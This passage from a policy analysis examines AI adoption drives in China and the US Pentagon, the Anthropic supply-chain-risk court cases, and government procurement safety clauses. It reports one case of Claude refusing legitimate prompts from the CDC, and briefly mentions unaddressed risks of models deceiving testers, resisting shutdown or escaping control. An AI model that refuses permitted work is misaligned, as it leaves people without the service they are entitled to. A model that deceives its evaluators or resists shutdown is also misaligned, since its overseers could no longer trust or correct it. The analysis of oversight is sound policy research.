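The lack of recorded injuries is weak evidence of safety, because if a doctor accepts a wrong suggestion from the model, the medical record may show only the doctor's decision. The claimed benefits are just as uncertain. The commentary *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025) reports that the model made following up patients 40 times as efficient, but this could mean only that software sends messages faster than nurses make phone calls. An expert quoted by The Wire China said that China did not yet have all the training, testing and monitoring that medical AI needs.

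### Installed but rarely used

The best evidence on actual use is *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 571 medical professionals at 102 institutions. In the survey, 43.3% said their institution had deployed DeepSeek, but 80.4% of all respondents had never used it to write clinical records.

Some of those people had no access to DeepSeek. About 247 of the 571 respondents worked at institutions that had deployed it, and 112 of the 571 had ever used it for records. Even if all 112 worked at those institutions, at least 135 of the 247, or about 55%, had not used it for records.

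Some of them may have used DeepSeek for other things, such as looking up a rare disease. Liu and colleagues recruited through professional networks and online platforms, so their respondents may have been more interested in AI than most doctors. If so, actual use would be even lower. The survey also doesn't show why people didn't use the tool. A hospital might have installed it to please officials, or might have meant well but chosen a clumsy product. More than half of the respondents had ethical concerns, although about three-quarters thought it valuable for training and professional development.

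Regulators were clearly worried about adoption in name only. *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and the NDRC issued in October 2025, told government departments to avoid "digital formalism" and not to build systems they didn't need, chase technological leadership for its own sake or force staff to use AI. The NDRC therefore coordinates a campaign with a 70% target while telling government departments not to adopt AI for show. The two instructions are compatible only if someone measures useful adoption, which the State Council has not defined.

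China has seen this problem with AI infrastructure. Plans for more than 500 new data centres appeared in 2023 and 2024, and the companies behind them included an MSG maker and a textile firm. Many of the finished buildings stood unused in 2025, as Thome notes, but they would still have counted towards any target for data centres.

In the October guidelines, regulators suggest that companies build and run the systems while government offices pay according to use. This could help, because a supplier would earn little from a chatbot nobody opens and so would have a reason to fix what users dislike. However, the supplier would also earn more if staff needed five attempts to get one good answer.

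### What government offices must check

Chinese companies that offer generative AI to the public must register their algorithms and undergo a security assessment. Under the October guidelines, government offices should use only registered models that are proven on the market for general work such as answering questions and drafting documents. For specialised work, such as helping law enforcement, they may use models they have trained on their own data.

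After choosing a model, an office should test the algorithms, the answers, the connected data and the system's security weaknesses before launch. Once the service is running, the office should monitor its accuracy, keep and audit logs, report incidents and prepare for emergencies. The service must warn users on screen about the model's limits and label its output. Answers to the public need review, which can be done by a person, by an automatic filter or by comparing the answers of several models.

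Much of the remaining text concerns content restrictions and secrecy. Offices must filter illegal or sensitive material and decide which questions the model should refuse. Staff must not enter state secrets into unclassified systems. Filters for sensitive political content might make a government chatbot less useful to citizens, and they do not make its medical or tax advice more accurate.

The list is sensible and fairly complete for ordinary software failures, but it is much looser than NASA's rules for the Apollo computer. The regulators set no maximum error rate and no rule for withdrawing a model after certain kinds of failure. They call the guidelines a "basic reference", so an office has some discretion over how much testing is enough. The guidelines cover only government departments. Jiang and colleagues want China to extend its existing rules to the organisations that adapt and use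 medical models, because a hospital's choices affect safety as much as the developer's.

Counties should generally use their province's or city's model rather than build their own. This probably improves safety, because small offices are unlikely to have anyone who can test a model properly. But sharing a model also means one faulty update could reach every county in a province, much as the Liberty ships shared the same weak hatch corners. A province could reduce this risk by releasing updates to a few counties first.

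### Risks outside the rules

The State Council's policy lists three dangers of AI models: decisions that nobody can explain, invented answers and bias. In November 2026 the market regulator gave deepfakes and model "poisoning" as examples of common risks of generative AI, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). China and other countries are drafting an international guideline on these risks.

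None of these documents addresses whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, deceive the people testing it or resist being shut down. That omission is reasonable for a chatbot that explains parking permits. Dangerous capabilities are also easier to check once, at the developer, than in thousands of offices. But this check has to happen before release, because anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep using it whatever the regulator later decides.

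The closest thing to a rule about control is the requirement that AI in government play only a "supportive" role. If a person makes every important decision, someone has a chance to catch even an unexpected fault in the model before it causes harm. This depends on that person checking the model's output, and the JAMA paper casts doubt on whether people will.

It also fits badly with the government's interest in agents. The October guidelines encourage departments to explore them, and the State Council counts them towards its 70% target. *政务智能体发展研究报告* (2025), by the state research institute CAICT and Peking University, defines a government agent as a system that can decide independently, call on tools and carry out tasks, and describes these agents as moving from trials towards large-scale use. An agent that sorts incoming complaints can still be supportive, but one that rejects applications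 by itself is not. The guidelines don't specify how much an agent can decide before it stops being supportive.

At the same event on 3 November 2026, Wang said that China would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and create safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). China had no national AI law at that point, and more than 700 million people were already using generative AI. These standards could include tests for dangerous capabilities during training, before any office or hospital gets the model. Some coverage linked the plan to fears that AI could escape human control, according to the news digest AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), but no published text or timetable confirmed that the standards would cover that risk.

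### More users or better models?

Officials justify AI Plus by arguing that using AI will help improve it. Wang said that China would let practical applications drive technical innovation, according to Yicai's *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系，细化落实重点行业实施方案* (2026). CNNIC likewise describes a virtuous circle of computing power, models and data, and cites more than 120,000 high-quality datasets. That circle depends on feedback from users reaching developers, but DeepSeek mostly spread through hospitals and government offices without a channel for that feedback.

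A hospital that downloads R1 pays DeepSeek nothing. In the survey by Lv and colleagues, every hospital that disclosed its method ran the model on its own machines, so records of doctors' questions and corrections stayed there. This helps protect patients' privacy, but DeepSeek gets neither the revenue nor the data that helped the facial recognition companies after they won police contracts. DeepSeek may still have gained a reputation that attracted engineers and paying customers, and its staff could read public reports of faults.

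The hospitals and the companies that installed the systems probably did more of the learning. Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai built a specialised model for heart disease, and Xiangya Hospital in Changsha used more than 2.5 billion medical records to create over ten disease databases. At least three of the top 20 hospitals ran DeepSeek on Huawei's Ascend chips, which gave Huawei more customers to learn from. These products could become valuable, but a better heart model in Shanghai can improve DeepSeek's next general model only if the hospital shares what it learned.

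Chinese models improved between early 2025 and late 2026. During that time, the country's AI computing power grew by 177% in one year, according to CNNIC, and developers found better training methods. Either could explain much of the progress. Nobody has compared models whose developers received feedback from hospitals or government offices with similar models whose developers did not, as Beraja and colleagues compared police contracts with more and less data. The evidence therefore supports the claim that mass adoption spread the models widely, but gives little reason to think adoption made them more capable.

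The NDRC's newer plans look more promising for learning. The NDRC wants to start with dangerous, dirty or difficult work, such as mining and disaster rescue, where using even an imperfect machine may be safer than sending a person. It is also building national pilot bases for manufacturing, energy, transport and medicine, where companies can share computing power, models and data while they solve problems common to an industry. A base can record failures in one place and pass them to the developers before thousands of sites depend on the product. The hospitals of February 2025 had no way to do this.

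## The Pentagon's order to adopt AI quickly

American military organisations received written orders to adopt AI, whereas China's local governments installed DeepSeek's models without a national order. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), told the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The department sent his strategy memorandum to its senior leaders and commanders (Department of War, 2026), and it binds them far more tightly than China's AI Plus policy binds companies. In it Hegseth accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

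The order required the Pentagon to adopt AI quickly, but it didn't make anyone give up a better foreign product. Hegseth promised staff "America's world-leading AI models", and the strongest public models in 2026 were American anyway. In this respect the order resembles the purchases for Minuteman and Apollo more than Brazil's computer reserve.

### Deadlines, waivers and usage figures

Hegseth set up seven lead projects. One is GenAI.mil, a portal that gives staff access to commercial models. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents to help commanders with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Most of the other orders have deadlines, counted from 9 January.

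| Order | Who must carry it out | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at least three AI projects to follow the lead projects | Each military department, command and agency | 30 days |
| Appoint a person to lead the use of AI | Each service chief and combatant commander | 30 days |
| Hand over an up-to-date catalogue of data | Military departments and other components | 30 days |
| Set benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models | The department's AI office | 90 days |
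| Put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts | The under secretary for acquisition | 180 days |
| Demonstrate the lead projects with users | Project leaders | 6 months |

The AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), must also arrange with suppliers to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth made this "a primary procurement criterion". He gave the same status to objectivity, but not to reliability or any other criterion. By objectivity, he means that a model answers truthfully and has no "ideological tuning".

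A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory" requirements, a broad category covering rules the department made for itself, as opposed to laws passed by Congress. The department adopted its ethical principles for AI in a 2020 memorandum, so under the order as written, the board could waive those too.

Hegseth wants to remove "blockers" to several activities, including testing and certification. It is unclear whether he wants to remove obstacles to testing, which would make the military safer as well as faster, or to cut testing that slows other work, which would make it less safe. A speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* is also ambiguous, because he again lists "test and evaluation" among the areas whose barriers the department now treats as operational risks.

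Under the order, adoption is a measure of success. The CDAO must track how much people use each AI system and how it affects missions, and these figures will largely decide which systems keep their funding. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. Counting use is better than counting installations, because a tool that nobody opens will lose its funding. But use is much easier to measure than effects on missions, so officials may rely on it even though a popular tool can still give wrong answers. Hegseth named no measure of serious errors, although the mission figures could in principle include them.

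### Three million people with access

The department launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 for its 3 million military and civilian staff, as GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports. By September 2026, more than 2 million people were using it in a single week, about two-thirds of those with access.

Hegseth's orders bind commanders and officials. Everyone else gets access to the portal, encouragement to experiment and a promise of rewards for new ways of working, but the strategy doesn't order individual staff to use it. Staff still face indirect pressure, because commanders whose AI projects compete for money on the basis of usage have a good reason to ask subordinates why they haven't logged in.

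It's hard to tell how many of the 2 million use AI because of the pressure. Many office workers use AI without being ordered to, and a portal approved for government work removes an obstacle for people who handle sensitive documents. Access alone may explain most of the growth. The weekly figure also counts someone who asked one question the same as someone who used the portal all day.

One use is writing the reports that Congress requires. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that AI can draft in five hours a report that would otherwise take staff 200 hours, according to Fortune (2026). He gave this as an illustration, and it's unclear whether the five hours include checking the draft. The department owed Congress about 1,400 such reports in 2020. If AI saved 195 hours on each, the total saving would be 273,000 hours a year, or the work of about 140 full-time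 staff. That would be useful, but tiny for an organisation of 3 million people.

### A small customer for the laboratories

In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement worth up to 200 million dollars with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. It made agreements with the same ceiling with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Actual payments could be far lower. Even at the maximum, each company would receive about 100 million dollars a year. That is less than 1% of annual revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic, which each bring in well over 10 billion dollars a year.

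The portal's users are a similarly small addition. More than a billion people use AI, so 2 million military users add roughly 0.2%. If AI got cheaper with use at the 20% rate that Irwin and Klenow found for memory chips, which is a generous assumption, an extra 0.2% of use would lower the cost by 0.06%. If military staff also used AI ten times as heavily as other people, the cost would fall by 0.6%. Prices drop by 0.6% in less than a day at the 13-fold annual rate of decline that Roodman and Bye measured.

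In 1962 the federal government was the only customer for integrated circuits, whereas in 2026 Hegseth was trying to keep up with a commercial AI industry that was growing without the Pentagon. He described the military's race as "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" and planned to draw on hundreds of billions of dollars of private investment in computing power. He also promised "substantial resources" for the department's own computing, but didn't name a sum. If the sum turned out to be comparable to what the AI laboratories spend, military demand could start to affect the most advanced models.

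Learning by using is also weaker than the number of users suggests, because Anthropic couldn't see what the department's staff typed into Claude and learned about problems only when the department told it. This restriction is sensible for secrecy, but millions of conversations could take place without improving the next model.

Data could matter more. Hegseth wants developers to use two decades of "combat-proven operational data", and he gave the CDAO power to release any of the department's data to people with a security clearance and a valid purpose. An official who refuses a request from the CDAO has seven days to justify the refusal. Like the Chinese police video, these records have no close commercial substitute. But a company that trains a model on classified drone footage will probably not be allowed to sell that model to anyone else.

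So the strategy will probably affect military applications most. The department reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. One of them, Maven, picks out objects in images and video so that commands can locate them quickly. Commercial customers have little reason to pay for such systems, and many would not exist without military buyers. Additionality is therefore high for these applications and close to zero for the general models underneath them.

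### Thirty days to test a new model

The requirement to deploy new models quickly has some safety benefits, since a newer model may make fewer mistakes than the one it replaces. Hegseth requires only that the CDAO be able to deploy a model within 30 days, so a unit could still wait. But a supplier that wants two months to test a military version will score worse on a primary criterion than one that hands the model over immediately.

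Whether 30 days is enough depends on the task. If a system passes $n$ independent tests without a serious error, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate $p$ satisfies

$$p < 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Testers need about 30,000 tests without a serious error to show that a model makes one in fewer than one case in 10,000. If the tests are written questions that a computer can mark, they can easily run 1,000 a day for a month. A system that has to recognise targets from a moving vehicle may need a field exercise for each realistic test. Thirty successful exercises, one a day, would show only that it probably fails less than 10% of the time. The results also apply only to conditions like those of the test, and an enemy will try to create different ones.

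Some testing continued despite the hurry. According to evidence in the Anthropic litigation, the department and its cloud providers tested the security of every new Claude model and evaluated its answers before approving it for operations. They used prompts modelled on real work and compared the results with those of other models and people. Anthropic didn't run or supervise these evaluations.

The office that oversees the testing of weapons under realistic conditions fared worse. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. He expected to save $300 million a year. Staffing partly recovered after a temporary funding law paused layoffs government-wide that November. The AI strategy didn't cause the cut,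 which came eight months earlier and affected the testing of all kinds of weapons. But when Hegseth asked for AI in the field within weeks, the department had far fewer people to check whether it worked.

### Three of ten posts filled

The department's separate Responsible AI programme is meant to make its AI safe and trustworthy. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the CDAO had filled only three of the programme's ten authorised posts by February 2026. The council that coordinates the programme across the department didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an article on the GAO report, adds that during this gap officials from four parts of the department ran into problems the council could have helped with. CDAO officials blamed other priorities,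 including work on a set of tools for generative AI.

The lapse began before Hegseth took office, and the council was meeting again by the time he issued his strategy, so the neglect of the programme predates the push for speed. The department has accepted GAO's two recommendations, to define how the council works and to address the staff shortage.

GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the principles of Responsible AI, and three weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor what the system produced, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. The projects included weapons that recognise targets (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). These were ten selected projects out of 378, so they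 can't show how common these gaps are. A project could also have good safety requirements that nobody had matched to the official principles, but not knowing whether anyone will monitor the system is harder to excuse.

The department's structure makes the shortage more serious because one official now oversees both the people who write the safety rules and the board that can waive them. In August 2025 the department moved the CDAO under Michael, who also runs the Barrier Removal Board and receives monthly reports on how fast the lead projects are moving. Some analysts feared that the move would bury the department's AI work. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, said it let the office act much faster (Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026)), and he may well be right.

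GAO's findings concern staffing and safeguards, not how often military AI makes mistakes. Few errors are on the public record, and mistakes in classified systems may stay secret. In one publicly known failure in 2025, Claude refused to answer some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which has stricter safeguards than the government version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government later cited this episode in court as evidence that Anthropic's restrictions could interfere with government work.

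### The two restrictions Anthropic kept

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system chooses a target and attacks it by itself. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

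Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons largely because of reliability. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Michael that the company's training and testing gave it no confidence that Claude could do the job safely, and that a mistake could kill people. Anthropic also considered "lawful" too weak a limit on surveillance, because AI can combine scattered information about millions of people in ways that Congress didn't foresee when it wrote the existing rules. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

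Michael worried that a supplier could interfere with operations. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. Anthropic had offered this as flexibility, but an officer could reasonably see it during an operation as a company's veto. Then an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Michael concluded that the company might disable its software, although Amodei confirmed that Anthropic did not object to that use.

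On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept or be declared a "supply chain risk", a label meant to keep compromised technology out of government systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. This second threat implies that the government needs Claude, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as too dangerous to use.

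Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products immediately, but gave agencies that relied on them, such as the defence department, six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. Within days, agencies including the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs had cut off access to Claude, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons had told teams to pause work that used it.

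The government didn't consistently treat Anthropic as dangerous. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract to say "we are very close here". In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had started using Mythos, a new model that Anthropic was offering for defence against cyberattacks.

### Two laws, two rulings

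Hegseth had excluded Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department, 2 to 1 |
| Law | Section 3252, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct can create a risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
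| Conduct covered | Sabotage or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| Court's view of the motive | Punishment for public criticism | Refusal of an essential contract term |

Judge Rita Lin in California found that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it. The government retreated from its claim that there might be a back door, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. It was left with its distrust of Anthropic, which was based mainly on the company's statements to the press. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against protected speech. But she noted that the department was free to choose another supplier, which neither side disputed.

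The appeals court took the department's fears more seriously. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court also reasoned that even without a back door, the company can change how Claude behaves whenever it trains a replacement, and the military has to keep taking replacements because it can't rely on models "trapped in amber". Katsas accepted that the company had good intentions but held that the 2018 law covers manipulation whatever the motive.

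That argument is stronger than the one about a back door, and the department's own strategy strengthens it. An agency that wants every new model within 30 days has to trust the developer several times a year, instead of once if it tested one version and kept it for two years. But this is true of any supplier, including the ones that replaced Anthropic. Careful testing of each version would address the risk directly, and Lin noted that the government's record did not discuss why such testing would be insufficient.

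Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the appeals ruling. She read "manipulate" in light of the surrounding words, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant deception, not a company openly enforcing its contract. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier could face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being deemed a security threat.

The California court struck down the designation under the 2010 law, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work for now, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026),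 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### More leverage than the money suggests

Hegseth used the Pentagon's position as a customer to get safety restrictions removed, whereas the Apollo engineers, who bought a much larger share of their market, had used theirs to make suppliers test every chip. His ordinary leverage was the threat to buy elsewhere, which was credible because, as he told Amodei, he had many other suppliers. The strategy keeps that threat credible by requiring AI systems to have interchangeable parts, so that the department can replace one company's model without the main contractor's help.

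The ban on contractors added a threat that no private customer could make. Losing its agreement with the department would have cost Anthropic at most $100 million a year, but Anthropic presented evidence in court that the government's actions could lead to cancelled contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

This pressure achieved a lot before it failed. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in negotiation, while it still hoped for a deal. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the break. The agreement included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater", though as the head of a rival company he was not a neutral judge. The effect on other companies will be hard to measure, because suppliers that saw what happened to Anthropic may never propose restrictions.

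### Law, command and the supplier

The department replies that the law and the chain of command should decide how the military uses AI, because commanders answer to elected leaders and Amodei was not elected. Suppliers' rules would also differ and could change during a war, so an officer might not know in advance what a system would refuse to do. The "any lawful use" clause stops a company from adding its own limits but doesn't permit anything illegal.

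This serious argument is most persuasive about surveillance. How far a government may watch its citizens is a political question, and a company's terms of service are a poor way to settle it. Those terms protect people only while the company has the contract, and Anthropic couldn't check whether the department was following them.

The argument is less convincing for autonomous weapons. A manufacturer can tell the army that its bridge won't hold a 70-ton tank without claiming a veto over where the army goes. Similarly, whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer is a fact about the product that its developer is well placed to know. The department could have tested the claim that it can't. If Claude had performed well enough, there would have been little reason left for the restriction. Otherwise, the department would have needed a similar rule itself.

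The reply also holds only if law and command set real limits. Hegseth's strategy removes suppliers' restrictions and also lets a board waive the department's own rules to move faster. The board can't waive the law, but Anthropic complained that the law on surveillance hasn't caught up with AI. Congress could write both of Anthropic's restrictions into statute. They would then bind every supplier and every future secretary, and the department could no longer object that a company had imposed them.

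## Safety terms in government contracts

The Pentagon used its position as a customer to remove restrictions from AI contracts, but a government can also use its purchases to add safety requirements. American officials did this with cars decades before they tried it with AI, so there has been time to see the results.

### Safety standards for federal cars

In the early 1960s the United States had no national safety standards for new cars. Congress began with a procurement condition, which suppliers must meet to sell to the government. *Public Law 88-515* (1964) let the federal government buy only passenger vehicles that met safety standards set by the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government. The first standards applied to 1967 models and called for features such as padded instrument panels, seat belt anchorages, dual brakes and impact-absorbing steering columns.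 The requirement is still in the US Code in 2026, as PolicyRisk's *Title 40, §17102* shows.

National rules followed quickly. *Public Law 89-563* (1966) required the Secretary of Commerce to set standards for all new vehicles and to base the first ones on existing standards. GSA's list was an obvious starting point, and many of the first national standards covered the same features. The purchasing rules therefore influenced the content of the national rules, but probably did little to bring about the law. Cars built to GSA's standards were only just going on sale when President Johnson signed the act in September 1966, so nobody had evidence from the road that the standards worked. The act was also much stricter than the administration's original bill, according to the University of Delaware Library, which suggests pressure in Congress.

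In early 1968, GSA was short of bids. One of its officials told a Senate hearing on the cost of safety equipment that the main problem was a legal limit of $1,500 on the wholesale price of a sedan. Walberg (1968) reported that the agency was considering compact cars, possibly including foreign ones for the first time. A buyer that demands safer products but can't pay more for them may find no willing seller. GSA could at least threaten to buy abroad, which an agency under a domestic adoption mandate can't do.

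Once national standards existed, GSA stopped trying to stay ahead of them. In 1970 the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, recommended that GSA "again" set stricter standards for government cars than for everyone else's. GSA did something similar with airbags more than a decade later.

### Six thousand eight hundred cars with airbags

For the 1985 model year, GSA asked for 5,000 cars with a driver's airbag. General Motors opposed the specification and only Ford bid, but one supplier was enough for the purchase to go ahead. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, joined GSA in buying the 5,000 Ford Tempos, and the Department of Defense bought another 300. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags* (1987), GSA ordered 1,500 more for 1987 at a cost of 12 million dollars, which works out to 8,000 dollars per car, airbag included.

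The airbag, like the integrated circuit, already existed when the government ordered it, but manufacturers had been slow to sell it. *Supplemental Driver Airbag System*, a technical paper on the Ford Tempo, traces several key components to an experimental programme of 1981.

The purchase was a useful trial. NHTSA counted 167 airbags that had inflated in crashes, in these cars and in police cars fitted with airbags later. It knew of none that had failed to inflate when it should have, and of only two that had inflated without a crash, neither of which hurt anyone. If NHTSA heard about every relevant crash, testers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.8% of airbags would fail to inflate when they should. This was good evidence that the airbags worked mechanically, but far too little to measure how many lives they saved.

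The trial came too late to explain the national rule. Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole signed an order on 11 July 1984 that required driver's airbags or automatic seat belts in all vehicles by 1989, according to Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* (2004). The government's Tempos were 1985 models, so they had no crash record when she signed it. Two months later, GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984) found that NHTSA had the authority to run the project as research and development.

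Safety campaigners argued that the government's purchase changed ordinary production by starting a competition between manufacturers. Ford later offered the airbag to other fleets, and several insurance companies bought cars with it. In 1988 Chrysler made driver's airbags standard on six car lines (Automotive Fleet, *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags*, 1988), but a simpler explanation is that Chrysler knew the federal deadline was close. Americans were buying roughly ten million new cars a year, so 6,800 government cars over several years could hardly have lowered the cost of airbags through production experience. At most, the order gave one manufacturer a reason to put its design into production and gave others evidence that it worked.

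The national rules did more than either purchase to make ordinary cars safer. A government can use a procurement condition to test a requirement on a few thousand vehicles, but it still has to pass a general rule to apply that requirement to everyone.

### One AI clause in three versions

In March 2026 GSA published a draft of clause 552.239-7001, a contract clause for AI. The clause carried out memorandum M-25-22 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which had told agencies to put certain terms into AI contracts, as *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* explains. After strong objections from industry, GSA published a revised draft in June. It issued the final wording at the end of September and made it mandatory for new contracts from 19 October.

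The table compares six provisions. The March entries come from GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and most of the June entries come from Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The October entries draw on the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), and Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026).

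| Provision | March draft | June draft | October version |
|---|---|---|---|
| American origin | American systems only, with no foreign components | "Maximize" use of models that American companies run; minor foreign parts allowed | Suppliers need not pass foreign-control terms down to fully open models or open-source components |
| Government's licence | Any lawful government purpose | Only the purposes of the contract | Clause overrides a supplier's conflicting terms, as in March |
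| Government data | No training of models on it | No training of models on it | Supplier must delete data and customised models when the contract ends |
| Incident reporting | Security incidents within 72 hours | Security incidents within 72 hours | Serious breaches of the clause within 72 hours |
| Disclosure | All AI systems used, and documents on request | Supplier may withhold source code, model weights and trade secrets | Documents on request, and summaries of the steps a system records |
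| Neutrality | No "ideological dogmas", with diversity policies as the example | Same principles, without the example | "Reasonable efforts" to be accurate and objective |

The March draft would have been a very strict domestic adoption mandate, because it banned components that any foreign entity had made, developed or controlled. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) notes that the ban covered even open-source data and research. Most modern software contains some open-source code from abroad, so few suppliers could have complied if GSA had enforced the ban literally. OMB had asked agencies only to maximise their use of American AI, and the June draft returned to that standard.

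GSA's October version gives relief from the foreign-control terms only to fully open models, which come with their training data and code so that others can inspect how the developer made them. Open-weight models come only with their weights, the numbers that training produces. DeepSeek and its main Chinese rivals publish weights but not training data, so their models don't qualify. The distinction makes some sense for security, since a buyer who has the training data can more easily look for hidden faults.

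On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record. They warned that removing these models later would take years. Their proposal goes further than GSA's October clause, which doesn't apply to AI that contractors use only internally. A ban on all federal contract work could, for example, affect a contractor whose programmers use a Chinese model to write government software. It would also leave agencies with one fewer cheap alternative when they bargain with American suppliers, though several strong American suppliers would remain.

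The licence in the March draft would have weakened safety terms. It would have let the government use an AI system for any lawful purpose. JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* links this condition to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The system could not have refused requests on the basis of the supplier's discretionary policies. Suppliers would not have had to retrain their models, so refusals trained into a model could have stayed, but they would have had to remove separate filters that blocked certain uses. In June GSA limited the licence to the purposes of each contract.

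The neutrality terms come from a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI" and OMB's December 2025 memorandum M-26-04 on how agencies should apply it. Under the March draft, a supplier whose contract ended because it broke the neutrality principles had to pay to remove its system, but there was no similar penalty for an unreliable or unsafe model. By October, most of the neutrality wording was gone. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually.

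The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the phrase could mean very different things to different people. This ambiguity is a practical problem as well as a political one, because suppliers can work to lower an error rate on tax questions but not to meet a standard that changes with the official who applies it.

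### What suppliers have had to do since October

The clause applies when the government buys a large language model, or a product in which one is an important feature, and puts government data into it. This includes chatbots, agents and AI writing tools. The March draft covered every kind of AI. GSA's narrower version leaves out systems such as facial recognition, whose mistakes can lead to wrongful arrests.

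Its most useful safety terms concern changes to a model. Before a supplier replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 days, or 15 days for a minor update. The agency can then run the same cases through both. If it runs 1,000 automatically marked questions a day for 15 days and the new version makes no serious errors, the agency can be 95% confident that the version makes such errors in fewer than about one case in 5,000. That is enough for a drafting tool, but may not be enough for a system that screens thousands of benefit claims a day.

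The agency can also suspend the system at any time, and may run its own tests on the system as its staff use it. A model can behave differently once a supplier adds instructions, filters and a search tool, so good results from the bare model don't prove that the finished product works. For a similar reason, NASA insisted that Apollo test chips come from the same production process as the flight chips.

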